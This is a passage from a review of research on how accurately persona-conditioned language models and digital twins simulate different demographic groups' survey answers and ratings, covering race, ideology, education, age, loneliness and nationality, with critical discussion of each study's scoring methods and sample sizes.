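| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Llama's and Qwen's personas disagreed far more than the real groups did, which supports the finding that tuned models exaggerate group differences. Nemo's personas disagreed about as often as the real groups, except on ideology. But their judgments had almost no relation to the real raters' overall majority, with kappas between −0.04 and −0.02, so personas can match the human rate of disagreement without being accurate.

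Black raters agreed with the other raters more when a comment was about Black people (kappa 0.67) than when it wasn't (0.47). Llama's Black persona had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.19 with those other raters, and the Black personas of Nemo and Qwen had kappas near or below zero for both kinds of comment. How well a judge does may therefore depend on whom a comment is about, but Occhipinti and colleagues' results don't separate out comments about a rater's own group.

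Piot and Parapar also prompted models to take a persona from one group and predict how another group would react. When Llama predicted Black people's reactions using a White persona, its agreement with Black raters was 0.47, compared with 0.17 when it rated from the persona's own perspective. But its agreement with all raters rose almost as much, from 0.15 to 0.43, so the new wording made Llama better at recognising hate speech in general, with little evidence of a gain specific to Black raters. Nemo and Qwen showed no consistent benefit.

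### The wording of the persona

The wording of a persona prompt could also affect which groups a judge represents badly. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of persona prompt across five instruction-tuned models. Some prompts assigned an identity directly, some described a third person, and others presented the facts as an interview. The prompts indicated race and gender with explicit labels or with a surname and title, such as "Ms. Garcia".

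Lutz and colleagues first had the models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas received the most stereotyped or repetitive descriptions. Names and interviews reduced this problem. In one extreme case, when prompted to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although all the prompts were in English. When the prompt used a Hispanic surname instead of the label, it wrote all of them in English.

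These descriptions show that wording affects stereotypes, but the researchers had no real self-descriptions against which to check their accuracy. They did measure accuracy on 100 US survey questions by comparing the spread of the models' answers with the spread in eight real groups. The models matched the real groups best for Black personas and worst for White personas. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the real groups' answers was about 0.12 for Black men and women and 0.15 to 0.16 for White women and men.

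This weakens any general claim that models are worst at imitating Black people. It doesn't directly contradict Occhipinti and colleagues' finding, because Lutz and colleagues measured opinions and didn't test the models without personas. A model given a Black persona could match real survey opinions relatively well and still predict offensiveness ratings less accurately than it would without the persona.

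The interview format also had different effects in the two studies. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, it reduced OLMo 2 7B's average distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the persona used explicit labels. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, switching to an interview format lowered the tuned judges' persona gain by 0.020 on average, while the base models' gain barely changed. The tuned judges' gain in the interview format was negative for all 16 groups, and for Black raters it fell from −0.027 to −0.035.

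Both results could be correct, because Occhipinti and colleagues compared each interview persona with an interview prompt that had no persona. If the interview format alone improved the judge's ratings, adding personal facts would produce a smaller gain, even if the final ratings were no worse. Their appendix reports only the gains for this test. A developer choosing between wordings would need each group's actual score with and without the persona.

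## Digital twins of Americans: income, education, worship and political extremes

Occhipinti and colleagues tested personas with only one or two facts about each rater. A digital twin is a language model that reads hundreds of a real person's earlier survey answers, then answers new questions as that person would. In principle, the extra detail should help most with people unlike the typical member of their demographic group.

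*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could predict the responses of 1,784 Americans who had already spent about two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. More than half the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic choices, classic psychology experiments and product prices. The participants then took part in up to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and completed the same studies in their place. The results measure how accurately it predicted each person's responses to survey questions and experimental tasks, not their preferences between chatbot answers.

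The accuracy score depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − average distance / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. The correlation measures how well the twins rank people, for example from least to most willing to share an article.

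| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The gain from the full persona was 0.014, less than a tenth of a step on a seven-point scale, while the average error was about one and a half steps. Nearly all of the gain came from demographics. The other answers helped the twins rank people but brought their predictions no closer to the real answers. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 rank them correctly, but each is off by one, as it would be if the twins predicted 3 for both.

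The 500 answers probably contained little information about many of the new questions, a problem that Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal information, along with up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation with the real answers stayed below 0.29. GPT-4.1 may therefore not be the main cause of the weak predictions.

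### Which people the twins matched worst

To find out whom the twins matched worst, Peng and colleagues averaged each twin's accuracy across all the outcomes. They trained a model to predict that average from the participant's demographics and drew partial dependence plots, which show how the model's predictions change with one characteristic.

To make such a plot for education, the researchers set every participant's education to "graduate degree", leave everything else unchanged, and average the model's predictions. They repeat this for each level of education and plot the averages. This helps separate education from income, which a simple comparison of graduates with everyone else would mix together. But it requires predictions about unlikely people, such as high earners who left school early, and the plot is only as reliable as the fitted model.

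Twins tended to be more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, and for those who attended religious services moderately often. The paper shows these differences in charts but doesn't give their sizes in the text, so their direction is clearer than their practical importance.

The twins matched people at both political extremes less well than they matched moderates. A simple bias against conservatives should instead make predictions worse at one end and better at the other. Park and colleagues also found little partisan bias when they tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 92 survey questions related to ideology. Its answers were on average 0.03 standard deviations too liberal when it was given only demographics, and 0.01 too conservative when it was given people's interviews and other survey answers.

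A more likely explanation is compression, meaning that the twins' answers vary less than real people's, as they did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose every twin answers 4 on a seven-point scale. Accuracy is 1 for a person who also answers 4, but only 0.5 for a person who answers 1 or 7. If people with strong political or religious commitments choose the ends of scales more often, their twins will score lower even if the model is not biased toward either side.

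Peng and colleagues don't test this explanation, but others could do so with their public data. If compression is the cause, twins of very liberal people should answer too conservatively, and twins of very conservative people should answer too liberally. If the cause is political bias in the model, both groups of twins should err in the same direction.

Compression doesn't obviously explain the pattern for education and income. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's training data may represent some groups better than others. Another possible cause is that the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, which would make them match well-informed participants better. People with less education may also answer less consistently.

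### Whether interviews close the gaps

Park and colleagues' study can test the last possibility because it measured each person's own consistency. It also shows how much the gaps change when the model has the interview about the person's life, work, health, religion and politics. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column gives the same difference for people's own consistency.

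| Grouping | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Family income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Rich personal data narrowed the gaps by ideology, education and income. The education gap shrank most, from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is small enough to be due to chance. The demographic persona gave only age, sex, race, party and ideology, so the model had no direct information about schooling or income until it received the richer data.

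In every condition, predictions were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and people with family incomes under $10,000. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' results, although only about 24 of the 1,052 participants hadn't finished high school. Both groups were also the least consistent, which explains some of the lower accuracy.

When the model had the interview, the gap by race grew from 1.8 points to 3.6 (95% interval for the increase 0.8 to 2.9), and the gap by religious attendance also grew. The interviews didn't necessarily make the model less fair. A judge with little information about anyone makes many errors in every group, which can hide differences in how consistent people are. With more information, its accuracy approaches each person's own consistency, and those differences start to show. With both the interview and the survey answers, no gap was larger than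 the gap in people's own consistency.

That comparison doesn't prove that the judge fell equally short for every group. The best-predicted group may not be the most consistent one, so the 3.9-point gaps in accuracy and consistency could involve different people. Proving it would require comparing each group's accuracy with its own consistency.

Personal data raised overall accuracy by about 12 points here, far more than in Peng and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that Park and colleagues' personal data had more to do with the questions. By Claude's reading of 200 transcripts, the interviews stated the answer to about 10% of a person's survey questions and stated or implied the answer to about 41%. The newer model isn't the main reason, because Park and colleagues found a similar gain with GPT-4o, from 56.2% to 68.3%.

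The participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger. Claude found a basis for predicting their choices in only 5.5% of cases, and the interviews and survey answers didn't improve its predictions. People's preferences between chatbot answers may be just as hard to infer from a life story.

Four of the researchers have a financial interest in Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. They collected the data before either company existed but made their revisions afterwards.

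### Two studies that disagree about moderates

Peng and colleagues' digital twins predicted political moderates best, but in Park and colleagues' study, moderates were the worst-predicted ideological group when the model had the interview, with or without the survey answers. That study included about 300 moderates, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

The two studies score predictions differently, which could account for much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues give partial credit for a near miss, while Park and colleagues count only exact matches. In this invented example, a judge predicts answers on a seven-point scale:

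| | Moderates | Strong conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3, 4 and 5, one third each | 7 for 60% of people, 3 for 40% |
| Judge's prediction | 4 | 7 |
| Exact matches | 33% | 60% |
| Accuracy with partial credit | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The judge is rarely exactly right about moderates but never far off, whereas it is usually right about conservatives but makes large errors when it is wrong. Moderates therefore rank worst on exact matches and best when near misses count. Scoring both studies' predictions both ways would show how much of their disagreement comes from the scoring method.

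Moderates were also the least consistent ideological group in Park and colleagues' study, and a judge can infer little from the label "moderate". The simulations relied too heavily on ideology. Its average correlation with people's attitudes was 0.26 in reality, but 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Relying on ideology would help predict people whose views are typical of their side, but not those who call themselves moderate because they hold a mix of liberal and conservative views.

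The evidence that judges do worse at the political extremes therefore depends on the measure. Peng and colleagues' score is more useful if large errors matter much more than small ones. A judge that chooses between two chatbot answers is either right or wrong, so exact matches are the closer comparison. Neither study shows which political group a judge of chatbot answers would predict worst.

### Personas on the World Values Survey

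Most developers don't have 500 answers or a two-hour interview for each user, so personas are more often a short list of demographic facts. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of persona on the US part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political attitudes. Each persona included up to eight facts: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

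Two small open-weight models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, answered 31 questions for more than 2,300 respondents, giving over 70,000 predictions to compare with real answers. Each model also answered without the persona. Random guessing would match the real answer 27.3% of the time. Adding the persona lowered Llama's exact matches from 37.0% to 36.6% and raised Qwen's from 39.1% to 39.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. A second score, which gave partial credit for near misses, fell slightly for Llama and didn't change for Qwen.

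Most questions also showed little change. A few accounted for the largest gains and losses, but the text names only one, about confidence in the United Nations. The persona increased both models' exact matches on that question. The questions where personas did the most harm appear only in a chart.

The effects on subgroups were uneven. The table shows the percentage of exact matches without and with the persona for some of the groups that changed most, along with two larger groups for comparison.

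| Group | Llama 2 13B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a job | 39.2 → 30.6 | 38.1 → 35.6 |
| Other Christian | 36.3 → 34.0 | 37.1 → 38.5 |
| Buddhist | 34.7 → 36.0 | 40.9 → 38.3 |
| Lower education | 32.9 → 36.2 | 33.7 → 36.1 |
| Low income | 34.7 → 36.6 | 36.9 → 38.5 |
| Higher education | 38.4 → 37.5 | 41.3 → 41.3 |

People who had never had a job had the largest loss, 8.6 points with Llama. "Other Christians", a group of 95 people outside the main denominations listed, lost 2.3 points with Llama but gained 1.4 with Qwen. Llama improved for the 27 Buddhists, while Qwen got worse.

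Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas cause disproportionate distortions in underrepresented subgroups. Their results support a weaker claim, that scores for small groups vary more, as scores from small samples usually do. Some of those groups' scores improved. The researchers made about 180 comparisons between predictions with and without personas for individual subgroups. Chance alone would make about nine of them significant at the 5% level, and only a handful were. They also ran each prediction only once, so they couldn't measure how much the models' answers varied between runs.

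Another problem with the religion results is that the study classifies about 46% of respondents as atheists, far more than the share of Americans who describe themselves that way. The category probably includes everyone without a religious denomination. If the personas used the same label, they misdescribed many of these people, which could have made personas seem less useful than accurate ones would be.

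The results for education and income agree better with the other two studies. Without a persona, both models were least accurate for people with lower education and people with low incomes. The persona helped both groups, and it reduced the gap between lower and higher education from 5.5 points to 1.3 with Llama and from 7.6 to 5.2 with Qwen. The lower-education group had only 45 respondents, but the same gap appears in Peng and colleagues' and Park and colleagues' studies, which used different participants and models. This makes it the best-supported group difference in these studies of survey answers. The World Values Survey personas included neither political views nor religious attendance, so those results can't help settle the disagreement about moderates.

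Llama 2 dates from 2023, and both models are much weaker than current ones. But Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found that newer models with demographic personas still fail to produce close matches for many real people. They used 100 questions from the same US survey and 100 from a 2024 election study. For each real respondent, they found the simulated person whose full set of answers was most similar, and compared the distance between the two with the distance to the nearest other real respondent. They focused on the people who were hardest to match. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be, and higher scores are worse.

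Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the election study. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real distribution did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25. It had the advantage of access to the real distributions, but it ignored how one person's answers fit together. More capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to the program's score or beat it in some settings, but none matched a statistical model that also accounted for how pairs of answers were related.

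## Survey benchmarks: religious practice, political affiliation and age

The digital-twin studies covered only Americans. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured the group-level accuracy of 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, but none records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

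The prompt tells the model that it is a group of people with certain shared characteristics. Instruction-tuned models then estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, rather than imitating one person at a time.

The score starts from the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the real group. Hu and colleagues compare this error with the error of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same percentage:

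score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uniform guess's error)

Suppose a group splits 60%, 30% and 10% over three options and the model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. Its error is 10%, because it assigns a tenth of the answers to the wrong option. The uniform guess has an error of 26.7%, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 10/26.7), or 62.5. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a negative score means the model did worse than the uniform guess. On a question where people split evenly, the uniform guess has no error and the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers divide by the uniform guess's average error across the dataset instead.

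The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, so current models would probably score higher.

### Accuracy for named groups

To compare groups, the team used the five surveys with enough participants: Afrobarometer, the European Social Survey, the International Social Survey Programme, Latinobarómetro and the American questions in OpinionQA. On each question, they scored a model's prediction for the whole population and then its prediction for one group, such as people aged 30 to 49. The table gives the average change in score for five leading model versions.

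| Trait named in the prompt | Change in score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 | 1.6 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 | 1.3 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 | 1.2 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 | 1.2 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 | 0.8 |
| Employment status | −3.03 | 0.8 |
| Education | −2.55 | 1.0 |
| Marital status | −1.80 | 0.9 |
| Age | −1.50 | 0.9 |
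| Gender | −1.24 | 0.7 |

Only religious practice is clearly separate from the rest. Political affiliation, religious affiliation and income are too close to rank. The uniform guess misplaced about 36% of answers on these surveys, so a fall of 9.91 points means the model misplaced only about 3.6 more answers in every hundred. For gender, it misplaced less than half an answer more per hundred.

A model's score can fall when the prompt names a group, even if naming the group improved the prediction, because the group's real answers differ from the population's. Suppose 50% of a country supports a law, but 80% of weekly worshippers do. A model predicts 50% for the country and 70% for weekly worshippers, so its error rises from zero to 10 points and its score falls. If it had predicted 50% for worshippers too, its error would have been 30 points. Naming the group therefore reduced the error by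 20 points, which is a positive persona gain despite the lower score.

Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which demographic groups differed most. When every group answers a question the same way, a good prediction for the country is equally good for each group, and the fall would be close to zero. A more typical set would include more such questions, so the researchers describe the falls they measured as a likely upper bound.

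That choice may also have affected the order of the table. A question about abortion could qualify because regular worshippers and other people disagree, even if men and women hardly differ. Group size also matters. If women and a small religious group each differ from everyone else by the same amount, the national average is closer to the women's answers. Submitting the population's real answers as the prediction for each group would show how much of each fall comes from differences between the groups.

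All five surveys record age and gender, but only the European, Latin American and US surveys record religious practice or religiosity. The other two record only religious affiliation. Some of the difference between rows could therefore come from the countries and questions involved.

The table also combines the groups within each trait, so it doesn't show whether models did worse on devout people or on people who never attend services, or on conservatives or liberals. Digital twins of individual Americans were most accurate for people with moderate religious attendance and moderate politics, although the political result depended on the scoring method.

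In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which tested a survey simulator fine-tuned on human answers, the worst-predicted group also depended on the measure. The correlation between simulated and real answers was lowest for conservatives, at 0.17, compared with 0.22 for liberals and 0.29 for independents. But the average error was largest for liberals, at 0.65, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 for the other two groups. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and correlations tend to be lower in a group whose members give similar answers, so this is weak evidence that either side is harder to simulate.

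### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly across the options.

On the questions where people agreed most, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 the tuned models did worse than the base ones. On a question with two options, that entropy corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%, so many ordinary political disagreements fall in the range where tuning lowered the score.

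The researchers attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. In pretraining, a model does best if it gives some probability to everything people might write. Preference tuning rewards it for finding a response that raters like, so the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses. Hu and colleagues estimate that these narrower predictions lowered tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while the other effects of tuning, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

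However, the base models' advantage on divisive questions may not require much knowledge of people, because these models tend to spread their probability more evenly, as they did when rating text for Occhipinti and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also used different methods to get predictions from the two versions. They read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write percentages, because the tuned models did much worse with the direct method.

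A prediction that is too narrow does little harm when a judge only has to pick one reply for each user, but it would badly mislead a developer who wants to know how many users would dislike that reply. A certainty threshold like the one Dong and colleagues used would also work poorly, because the judge would seem certain about cases where people disagree.

### Age in the International Social Survey Programme

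Age had one of the smallest effects in SimBench, but studies that compare age groups disagree about which group models predict worst. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately models predict individual people's answers to the International Social Survey Programme. For each of ten topics, they gave the model demographic facts about 500 real respondents, such as age, education and religion, and counted exact matches. Most models were right 30% to 40% of the time on most topics, compared with 22% for random guessing.

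Wang and colleagues report that models predicted people over 55 more accurately than some younger groups on questions about government or social networks. They suggest that models associate these subjects more strongly with older people, or that older people have more settled political and social lives. The table below averages the accuracy figures by age for seven models in their appendix, covering the same two topics and two others.

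| Age | Government | Social networks | Family and gender roles | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 37.6% | 35.1% | 33.8% | 37.3% |
| 26–35 | 35.8% | 36.2% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| 36–45 | 35.7% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 39.3% |
| 46–55 | 36.8% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| 56–65 | 37.5% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Over 65 | 36.0% | 37.9% | 36.2% | 38.3% |

The advantage for older people is much less consistent than the summary suggests. On the topic of government, predictions were as accurate for the youngest group as for people aged 56 to 65, and among the least accurate for people over 65. On social networks, predictions were most accurate for people over 65 and least accurate for those aged 56 to 65. An explanation based on what models know about older people would have to account for that difference between neighbouring groups.

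Each of the four topics has a different worst-predicted age group. Topic may matter a great deal, or the differences may be mostly chance. With six age groups and 500 respondents per topic, a typical group has about 80 people. Accuracy varied by about eight percentage points from one respondent to another, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points. The appendix may also contain copying errors. For health, four models' figures for people aged 56 to 65, including the standard deviations, are identical to their figures for respondents in Oceania.

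Other evidence on age is inconclusive. In *Beyond the Mean*, people aged 55 to 69 had the lowest correlation (0.31, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the two younger groups), but all three groups had nearly the same average error. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a Singaporean study in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. That last group combines age with ethnicity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of age.

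### Loneliness and the reversed age gap

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) report a clearer error in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* They used a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden that asked people how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. The answers add up to a score from 3 to 9, where a higher score means more loneliness. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or older.

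The researchers asked three models to answer as one adult of a given country and age group. They repeated this 50 times with each of three opening sentences and compared the models' average scores with the real averages. This comparison measures group-level accuracy on survey answers. The table shows older people's average loneliness score minus younger people's, so a negative number means younger people are lonelier.

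| Country | Real people | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.23 | −0.93 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.65 | −0.86 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | +0.39 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Mistral clearly reversed the age gap in loneliness in three countries, and Terra reversed it in two. Nearly all of the error was in the estimates for older people, whose loneliness both models overestimated in every country by about 0.6 to 2.0 points. The models' averages for younger people were within about half a point of the real ones.

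DeepSeek got the direction of the age gap right everywhere, but it underestimated loneliness in both age groups. In Italy, its estimates were about 0.8 points too low for each group, so the errors cancelled and the estimated age gap was almost exactly right.

Li and colleagues also ran the prompts without an age, which shows how much the persona improves accuracy. Adding the age group made Mistral's averages less accurate in all four countries. In France, Mistral's average error doubled from 0.5 to 1.0. Adding the age group made DeepSeek's averages more accurate in all four countries, and the effect on Terra varied.

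The models may be able to predict loneliness better than their role-play suggests. When the researchers asked Terra to estimate the distribution of scores for each age group, it got the direction of the age gap right in every country. It estimated a gap of −0.85 in Italy, close to the real −0.89, but had produced +0.65 when playing individual Italians. The output format changed too, so the study can't show that role-play alone caused the error. But SimBench also asks tuned models for a group's distribution, so it could miss errors that appear when a model imitates one person.

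Terra's results depended heavily on wording. In Sweden, its age gap ranged from −1.70 to +0.90 across the three opening sentences. But Mistral's reversal in the other three countries appeared with all three opening sentences.

One possible cause is the stereotype that loneliness is mainly a problem of old age, though Li and colleagues caution that their experiment can't identify the cause. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in a study of emotional reactions to pictures, in which 17 models rated how pleasant 900 images were. Without an age in the prompt, the models' ratings closely followed people's average ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.89. When the prompt described an older adult instead of a young one, 16 of the 17 rated the images as less pleasant on average.

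The largest mismatch involved 54 images that the dataset flagged as sensitive but that people generally found pleasant. On a seven-point scale, the older persona lowered the models' ratings of these images by 0.85 points, while older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or older, so the 0.44-point estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.10 to 0.86). Still, both studies suggest that models predict that older people feel worse than they do.

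### How topic could decide which age group comes last

A model given only someone's age has to predict their answers from what it associates with that age. Adding the age will make predictions worse when the association is wrong, as it seems to be for older people's loneliness. The same model could therefore predict older people's answers well on topics where its associations are accurate and badly on others.

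The mix of questions would then determine the overall ranking. Suppose a model's average error on political questions is 4 points for older people and 6 for younger people, while on emotional questions it is 12 for older people and 4 for younger people. In a survey with 90% political questions and 10% emotional ones, the overall errors are 4.8 for older people and 5.8 for younger people, so younger people are predicted worst. With half of each kind, the errors are 8 and 5, so older people are predicted worst. For the same model, the ranking reverses once emotional questions make up more than a fifth of the survey.

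These studies differ in persona detail as well as topic. Wang and colleagues' personas gave many facts about a real person, such as whether they had a partner, while Li and colleagues' gave only country, age group and date. With less information, a model may rely more on age stereotypes. If the loneliness questions were run with fuller personas and the reversal disappeared, thin personas would be the main problem. Otherwise, the topic would matter more.

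### From survey answers to chatbot replies

None of these studies shows which users a judge of chatbot replies predicts worst. SimBench includes judgments by 173 raters in the United States and India of whether chatbot replies are unsafe, but Hu and colleagues used them only to test predictions for all raters together. A safety judgment also differs from a preference between two acceptable replies.

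Accurate group totals would not be enough either. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted their simulated survey answers so that the totals for each question matched the real ones. On the World Values Survey, this closed less than half the gap between each model's simulated people and a real sample, because the simulated people still didn't combine answers across questions the way real people do.

A mistaken belief about a group could still affect which reply a judge chooses. For example, a 70-year-old might ask a chatbot whether to move to a smaller flat and get two replies, one comparing the costs and the other focusing on staying in touch with friends. A judge that overestimates loneliness among older people might predict that this user would prefer the second, even if most people that age would prefer the first. The error would be much less likely if the user had asked for help with a spreadsheet.

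PRISM-X could provide a first test, since its participants reported their age and ranked chatbots after conversations about their own emotional wellbeing. Researchers could check whether GPT-4o was less accurate for older participants in those conversations than in the unguided ones, and whether the same was true for younger participants. Pooling all four kinds of conversation could hide an error that occurs in only one.

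## Nationality: which countries' residents are simulated worst

In a comparison of 59 countries, nine open-weight language models simulated people from Egypt, Jordan and Iraq among the least accurately, and people from Australia, North America and Europe the most accurately. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured the models' group-level accuracy on World Values Survey answers. The other country comparisons in this section also use survey answers, so none of these comparisons shows for which countries a judge is worst at predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies.

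### The gap between countries

Jian and colleagues' personas each described a group of people by country and two other traits, chosen from gender, age, education and income. A typical prompt tells the model that it is a woman from Iraq aged 18 to 24. The team built 2,420 of these groups, each with more than ten real respondents, and used 160 questions that people in all 59 countries had answered between 2017 and 2022. Writing the personas in five formats changed average accuracy by less than 1.3%.

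The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of the group who chose it:

accuracy = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

The divergence measures how far each of the two distributions is from their midpoint, then averages the two results. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

In one question, people had to choose between freedom and security. In Jordan, 90% chose security, but Qwen2.5 72B put all its probability on freedom when prompted in English. By this formula, its accuracy is 0.24. A prediction of 50% for each option would have scored 0.85, so a high score doesn't require knowledge of Jordan. Jian and colleagues don't report how a uniform guess would score across the whole survey, so it's hard to judge the accuracy figures below.

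| Model | Developer's country | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | China | 0.739 | 0.140 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | China | 0.675 | 0.096 |
| Llama 2 7B | US | 0.642 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | US | 0.628 | 0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 0.627 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3 70B | US | 0.623 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 0.602 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 0.539 | 0.102 |
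| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 0.538 | 0.111 |

GLM-4 was the most accurate model but also had the largest accuracy gap between countries. Its accuracy for its worst-predicted country was still about 0.66, higher than the average across countries for seven of the other eight models. For a developer who cared only about the worst-predicted country, GLM-4 would therefore be a better choice than a model whose accuracy varies less by country.

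GLM-4's predictions for Iraq were closer to Americans' real answers than to Iraqis' on more than half the questions. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the views of countries better represented in its training data. In their main example, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, while GLM-4 predicted about 40% for both. That example also fits a simpler explanation, since a model that spreads its probability too evenly will be closer to whichever country is more divided, even if it has no information about either.

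The gaps also appeared in a second survey, the International Social Survey Programme, where they ranged from 0.065 to 0.119. That test covered only 20 countries, more than half of them European.

### Wealth, internet use and other correlates

Jian and colleagues next compared accuracy with four groups of national characteristics. They used Spearman correlations, which measure how similar two rankings of the same countries are.

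| Family | Measures | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | GDP per capita | Positive for most models, especially GLM-4 |
| Technology | Share of people online; Global Innovation Index | Positive for most models |
| Governance | Six World Bank ratings, including rule of law and control of corruption | Positive for almost all models |
| Culture | Psychologist Geert Hofstede's six scores for national cultures | Positive for individualism and indulgence, negative for acceptance of unequal power, weaker for the other three |

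The paper shows the coefficients in a colour-coded chart, and its text gives only their direction and significance. The significant correlations must have a magnitude of at least about 0.26, which is the 5% threshold for 59 countries even before correcting for the number of tests.

These four families are not independent evidence, because rich countries also tend to have more people online and higher governance ratings. One underlying cause could explain most of the results in the table.

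None of these characteristics measures how much text about a country a model learned from. Internet use measures how many people are online, not how much they write or whether developers train on it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) used a closer measure, the amount of digital material in each country's language. This amount accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reflected national values, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. The error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the least material than for those with the most. But a language measure can't explain differences between countries that share a language, such as Mexico and Chile.

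### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested only one question but used much more detailed personas. The study sampled 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. Four models predicted each person's life satisfaction from more than 40 facts about them, including income, health, religion and how free they felt, so the study measures accuracy for individuals.

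On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were off by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80. A standard regression was off by 1.37, though it had learned from the real answers of 80% of the respondents before predicting the rest.

The researchers then split each country's error into the part that its residents' traits explain and the part left over. To estimate the first part, they fitted a regression that predicts the size of a model's error from a person's traits, then averaged the predictions across the country's residents. A separate effect for each country captures the second part.

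Suppose a model is off by 2.0 points for people in poor health and 1.4 points for everyone else, wherever they live. Its average error will be 1.46 in a country where 10% of people are in poor health and 1.64 where 40% are. The model looks worse in the second country, although it predicts people with the same health status equally well in both.

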